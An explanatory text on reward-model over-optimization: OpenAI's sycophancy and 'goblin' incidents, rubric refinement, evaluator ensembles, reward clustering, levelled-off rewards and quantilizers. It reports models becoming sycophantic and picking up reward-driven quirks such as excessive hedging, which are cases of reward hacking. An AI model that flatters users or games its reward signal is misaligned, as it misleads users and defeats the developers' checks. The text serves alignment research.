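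OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and because several changes happened at once, its account doesn't establish how much the new reward signal contributed.

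OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. Its user trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used to build the reward signal, so they were not an independent check on it.

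The second case was less serious. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The habit was most common in responses to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. These made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that for everyone else.

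OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problems without those words.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. It also reuses model-written answers as examples in later training, which can reinforce a habit after the original reward is removed. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

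## Should the top of the ranking be measured more finely or treated as a tie?

The choice depends mainly on whether the best answers differ in quality. If they do, and careful evaluators can agree on the difference, a developer can include that difference in the score. If the answers are equally good, the small gaps between a reward model's top scores are errors, and training can turn them into habits, such as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins.

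### Asking what separates two great answers

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues measure the top more finely by refining rubrics. They start with a pool of strong answers to a prompt and a rubric that a language model has written from the prompt alone. They then repeat three steps:

1. A language model scores every answer in the pool with the current rubric.
2. The two highest-scoring answers become a pair.
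3. Another language model reads the pair, works out what separates the two answers, and adds or rewrites criteria to capture it.

One of their prompts asks for the likely diagnosis for a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of her eye who now has chills, double vision and a congested optic disc. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly name a clot in a large vein behind the eyes, and each scores 18 out of 20. The refined rubric adds several criteria, including one for saying that the patient needs urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer says this, and the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

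The prompt asked only for a diagnosis, which both answers gave. A doctor might well care about the imaging, but the losing answer explains how the infection spread, which neither rubric rewards. The refinement recorded a difference that a language model noticed, without establishing that it was the one that mattered most.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, against different rubrics. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" ones from 16 leading models. The first three columns below show how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model, and the last two show scores on professional benchmarks.

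| Training method | General prompts | Health | Finance | HealthBench | PRBench-Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating great answers, no rubric | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% | 0.300 | 0.222 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 | 0.269 |
| Refined on one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 | 0.269 |
| Refined on one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 | 0.284 |
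| Refined on four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 | 0.296 |
| Refined on four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 | 0.302 |

Rubrics refined on better answers trained better models. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 12-point rise in health is well beyond chance, but the last point gained on general prompts may not be. On both general and health prompts, refining the rubric on one pair of great answers worked hardly better than training the model to imitate great answers, so most of the benefit there came from repeating the refinement.

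Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results, so that differences between a rubric writer and a judge wouldn't affect the comparison. The win rates therefore show that a rubric can train a model to produce answers that GPT-4.1 rates higher, though people may not prefer those answers.

In another experiment, they trained ordinary reward models on GPT-4.1's preferences in health. Adding pairs of Gemini answers to the training data raised the resulting language model's win rate from 26.8% to 30.7%, but its HealthBench score stayed at 0.30. Refined rubrics raised both measures. HealthBench and PRBench grade answers against expert-curated criteria, so gains on them are better evidence of real improvement than gains in win rate. But both benchmarks are still checklists, and a model trained on checklists may have an advantage on them.

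Refinement also improved accuracy, mostly on the stronger model's answers, as intended. On pairs of answers from the stronger Qwen model, rubrics refined on four great pairs agreed with GPT-4.1 49.2% of the time, up from 40.3% for the initial rubrics. On pairs from the weaker model, agreement rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%. The 49.2% isn't worse than guessing, because ties counted as wrong. It would be useful to know how many of the failures were ties, because a tie favors neither answer in training, while a reversal rewards the worse one.

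Refinement delayed over-optimization but did not prevent it. In longer training runs, models trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Models trained on rubrics refined with four great and diverse pairs declined much later.

Zhang and colleagues picked the general prompts by hand and kept only those with an objectively better answer. They left out creative writing, and give a request for a bedtime story as an example of a prompt with many good answers. Their results therefore support finer measurement when one answer is objectively better, but don't test it on prompts like Infinity-Chat's, where people disagree about which answer is better.

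### Averaging several reward models

A developer can also try to make the score more precise by averaging several reward models, hoping their mistakes will cancel. Coste and colleagues tested this in 2023 with groups of five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model took the place of people, but in some tests they reversed 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement. They compared the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

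In best-of-*n* sampling, all three rules did better than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the plain average still allowed over-optimization, while the two more cautious rules prevented it. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented over-optimization only when combined with a small KL penalty.

Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues tested the idea with real human preferences and got less encouraging results. Averaging helped, especially when the reward models had different pretraining, but it didn't remove errors that all the models shared. Language models trained to write factual summaries made them too short, and those trained for overall summary quality made them too long. The earlier results may have looked better because randomly reversed labels don't give every reward model the same bias, whereas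 people's preferences can.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out the arithmetic. If *J* evaluators each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the error in their average score has variance:

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging four evaluators with unrelated errors cuts the error variance to 25% of a single evaluator's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four cuts it only to 62.5%, and adding more evaluators can't bring it below 50%.

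In a test with models from three families, Afrin and Shihab found that four evaluators were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true number may be higher, because they measured errors against another model's scores, and they prove that random error in such reference scores is indistinguishable from an error that all the evaluators share.

They also prove a limit on how much worse the answer chosen by best-of-*n* sampling can be than the best candidate. When errors are light-tailed, the limit is proportional to the typical size of the error in the average score and to √(log *n*). Averaging four evaluators that amount to 1.5 effective ones lowers this limit by 18% compared with using one. Going from 16 candidates to 64 raises it by 22%, which exactly cancels the reduction.

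Looking for disagreement doesn't catch errors that all the evaluators share. Suppose every evaluator gives an extra point to answers written as lists. Their scores would be the same if lists really were a point better, so the scores alone can't be used to tell whether the extra point is deserved. A penalty for disagreement doesn't remove the extra point, because the evaluators agree on it. The developer needs outside evidence of quality, such as a program that checks the answer or ratings from people who weren't involved in training.

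More elaborate ways of combining scores didn't help much either. Afrin and Shihab used five evaluators to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. The plain average picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although 37% had at least one correct candidate. None of the five other rules, including taking the lowest score and two that adjust for correlated errors, was clearly better. Averaging all five evaluators beat using one of them by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The answers came from a very small model that was right only 3% of the time, so the test is better evidence about finding a rare correct answer than about choosing among good ones.

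### Turning close scores into ties

Reward clustering, which Viswanathan and colleagues propose in *Discretizing Reward Models*, removes small differences from the score without new training. The reward model scores each answer four times, each time with a random 2% of its internal units switched off (a technique called dropout). The spread of the four scores gives a rough estimate, σ, of how uncertain the score for that answer is.

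The method then calculates how likely it is that two answers' scores are within some distance Δ of each other. If the scores differ by *d* and the errors follow bell curves, the probability is:

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - d}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta - d}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$$

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The method groups answers so that every pair in a group has a probability above a chosen threshold. It then ranks the groups by average score and replaces each answer's score with its group's rank.

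Suppose three answers score 2, 6 and 12, each with an uncertainty of 3. Viswanathan and colleagues set Δ to 10 and the threshold to 0.8 for the Skywork models. With those values, the probability is 0.92 for the answers scoring 2 and 6, 0.83 for 6 and 12, and 0.50 for 2 and 12. The method groups the closest pair first, so 2 and 6 tie and 12 gets a higher reward. If the answer scoring 2 had not been in the batch, 6 and 12 would have tied. Whether two answers count as equal can therefore depend on which other answers the language model wrote.

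The table shows the effect on the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, with each measure before and after clustering.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | All correct on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

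Every reward model became better at recognising equally good answers and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. GRM changed the most, gaining 37 points of specificity and losing 14 of discriminative ability. Averaging the dropout scores without grouping them did not produce this gain, so the benefit comes from the grouping.

The loss from clustering looks larger in the last column. After clustering, GRM put every right answer above every wrong one for only about a third of the prompts. The average of discriminative ability and specificity still rose for all four reward models, but that average treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often aren't. Someone who asks for a Wimbledon champion isn't harmed if the system prefers one correct name to another, but is badly served if it can't tell a champion from a player who lost.

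Clustering also can't fix a ranking that is already wrong. In the Wimbledon example, Skywork V1 scored Cabal and Farah, two of the doubles champions, within 7 points of both wrong answers. If Δ were 10 and the dropout scores varied little, all four names would end up in one group. That is better than ranking Farah below a wrong answer, but it wouldn't train a language model to prefer either champion to a player who didn't win.

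### Does clustering train better models?

Viswanathan and colleagues first tested clustering on a bias they had planted. They built a dataset in which the preferred answer in 80% of the pairs was the one that followed an instruction correctly. In the other 20%, it was the one that used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe", though both answers were otherwise equally correct. They then trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to train a language model.

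When trained on the raw scores, the language model improved at first but later hedged so much that it followed instructions less well. It first said the answer to a riddle was most likely a casino, but by the end of training it was adding "possibly" to clause after clause. When trained on clustered scores, it hedged less and soon settled on a plain answer. The simpler remedy of clipping extreme scores worked well when only 10% of the pairs rewarded hedging but did very badly at 20%.

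The experiment shows that clustering can suppress a small, consistent preference. The researchers knew this preference was irrelevant because they had introduced it themselves. Clustering would also suppress a preference for a small but real improvement, such as recommending urgent imaging.

They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with raw and clustered scores from the four reward models, using two strengths of KL penalty, and tested the results on three benchmarks of maths and instruction following. They report that clustering was better in 10 of the 24 comparisons and not significantly worse in any. Clustering added about 15% to the training time.

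With only three runs on each side, a result of "not significantly worse" does little to rule out a real drop in accuracy. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, average accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 51.6% to 33.4%. This counted as no change because the standard deviation was 28.3 points. Two runs near 50% and one near zero would produce that average and standard deviation, and Viswanathan and colleagues report that one run failed by answering the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. With the weaker penalty, the same reward model's average fell from 50.1% to 47.8%.

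Clustering raised MATH accuracy most where training on the raw scores had lowered it. Llama scored 47.2% before any of this training. With ArmoRM and the stronger penalty, accuracy fell to 20.8% with raw scores and 45.1% with clustered ones. With GRM and the weaker penalty, it fell to 39.5% and 45.9%. In both cases, the developer would have done better not to train on that reward model. Clustering therefore seems more useful for limiting the harm from a bad reward signal than for improving results with a good one.

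### Rewards that level off

Instead of declaring a tie, a developer can make each further improvement count for less. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare each answer with a reference answer that is already good enough. If the reference scores $r_{\text{ref}}$, the new reward is:

$$u = \log \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

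Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that people prefer the answer to the reference. When an answer scores well below the reference, an extra point of score adds almost a full point of reward. Above the reference, each extra point adds less and less, and the reward can never exceed zero.

Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, ideal training multiplies the odds in favour of the slightly better answer by 10 using raw scores and by 1.01 using the new reward. At β = 0.1, the factors are about 10 billion and 1.1. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart, so the raw scores produce a very large change based on little evidence.

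The reference for helpfulness was the 85th percentile of the original model's answers to the prompt. For harmlessness, it was a stock refusal. Language models trained on the new reward beat those trained on raw scores at every KL divergence tested. They also took two shortcuts less often: writing answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

One of the evaluations favours the method because it counted a helpful answer as a win if the answer passed the 85th percentile, which is also where the reward flattens. But Wang and colleagues got consistent results at other percentiles, and a separate AI judge that used no such threshold also preferred the models trained on the new reward.

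The reference score has to suit the prompt. Using the same reference score of zero for every prompt gave worse results than using raw scores. This makes sense because Bradley–Terry training leaves each prompt's zero point arbitrary.

The new reward does not change the result of best-of-*n* sampling with one reward model, since it preserves the order of the answers. It can change the winner when a developer adds two rewards together. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same total, but the first answer gets a higher total under the new reward, because a very high score on one measure no longer makes up for a low score on the other.

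Levelling off also limits how much an overrated answer can gain. When β is 1, training can at most double its odds relative to an answer at the reference level, however high its score. A smaller β makes training optimize the score more strongly and raises this limit, to about 1,000 when β is 0.1.

### Picking at random from the top

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed another alternative to taking the maximum, which she called a quantilizer. It ranks the possible answers by score and chooses at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to how often the original model would give each one. A simple version draws 100 answers from the model and picks one of the ten highest-scoring at random.

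This puts a firm limit on the damage. No answer becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so for any kind of harm with a cost *c* that is never negative:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}[c]$$

The developer doesn't need to know what the harm is or which answers cause it. The original model only has to cause it rarely.

In the earlier example, a useless answer turns up once in 1,000 and always gets the top score. If each one lowers quality by 20 standard deviations, the original model's expected loss is 0.02 standard deviations. The table compares the expected loss with the gain in quality from the bell-curve formula, for a reward model whose scores correlate 0.8 with quality.

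| Share sampled (*q*) | Gain in quality | Chance of a useless answer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 1.40 | 1% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 2.13 | 10% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 2.69 | 100% | 20 |

Sampling from the top tenth gives most of the available gain and loses little to useless answers. At the top hundredth, the loss nearly cancels the gain, and at the top thousandth every answer is useless. The losses equal the bound because the useless answers always rank first. If they were scattered through the ranking, the losses would be smaller.

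The gain from a quantilizer at 10% is almost the same as from best-of-16. The quantilizer is somewhat safer because it can make an answer at most 10 times as likely, compared with up to 16 times for best-of-16. It gives up the chance to pick the very best answer, but that matters little if the order within the top tenth is mostly noise.

The bound applies to one round of selection. If a developer trains a model on the top tenth of its answers and repeats the process twice, each time with the newest model, an answer could become 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start. Choosing *q* also requires some idea of how much harm a bad answer could do, which the developer often doesn't know.

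### Which response fits which case?

A developer can test whether the top answers really differ by giving specialists a sample of close pairs and plenty of time to judge them. If the specialists agree on which answers are better, the difference is worth adding to the score. The medical example is probably such a case, because doctors could say whether an answer about a suspected clot should mention imaging. If the specialists stay split, or reverse their own verdicts a week later, a longer rubric would only make the score look more precise than it is.

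Small differences in quality take many comparisons to confirm. By ordinary statistical standards, showing that one answer is better takes about 35 comparisons when the quality gap is 1, and nearly 800 when it is 0.2. For a single pair, 800 comparisons are hardly worth collecting, because the user would barely notice the difference. But if the same feature appears in answers to hundreds of prompts, a developer can spread the comparisons across them and find out whether people generally prefer it. This is a good reason to measure features, as rubrics do, rather than individual pairs.

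Sometimes one answer is better but the evaluator misses the difference. Asking an AI judge to compare the two answers directly, or to state relevant expert knowledge before scoring, may reveal the difference, though the evidence for both methods is mixed. If nothing works, the developer should treat the answers as tied for now.

Split preferences are harder to handle. If 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want a long one, a tie stops training from eliminating the long answers, but it doesn't match each user with the length they prefer. Asking the user, or learning what that user prefers, would help more than either a finer score or a tie.

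The choice also depends on how strongly the developer will optimize for the score. In best-of-4 sampling, a small error at the top gives the user one good answer instead of another. In reinforcement learning with β at 0.1, a 60–40 preference multiplies the odds by about 58, and the model can then produce more extreme versions of whatever earned the reward. Rewarding an irrelevant feature can therefore do much more harm than wrongly treating two answers as tied, which loses at most the small difference in quality between them. Ties are the safer default when training will optimize strongly for the score.

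However, ties ignore small improvements that can add up over a long training run. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that clustering may slow learning and lower the best performance a model reaches. Ties also don't help when a terrible answer gets the top score, because it joins the top group. A quantilizer limits how often such an answer appears, but removing it requires an independent check on the highest-scoring answers.

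A developer can also combine the two approaches. A rubric counts only the differences it lists, so adding a criterion means claiming that one more difference matters. Zhang and colleagues let a language model add criteria whenever it identifies a difference between two great answers. A more cautious developer could keep a new criterion only if people who didn't write it prefer the answers that meet it.
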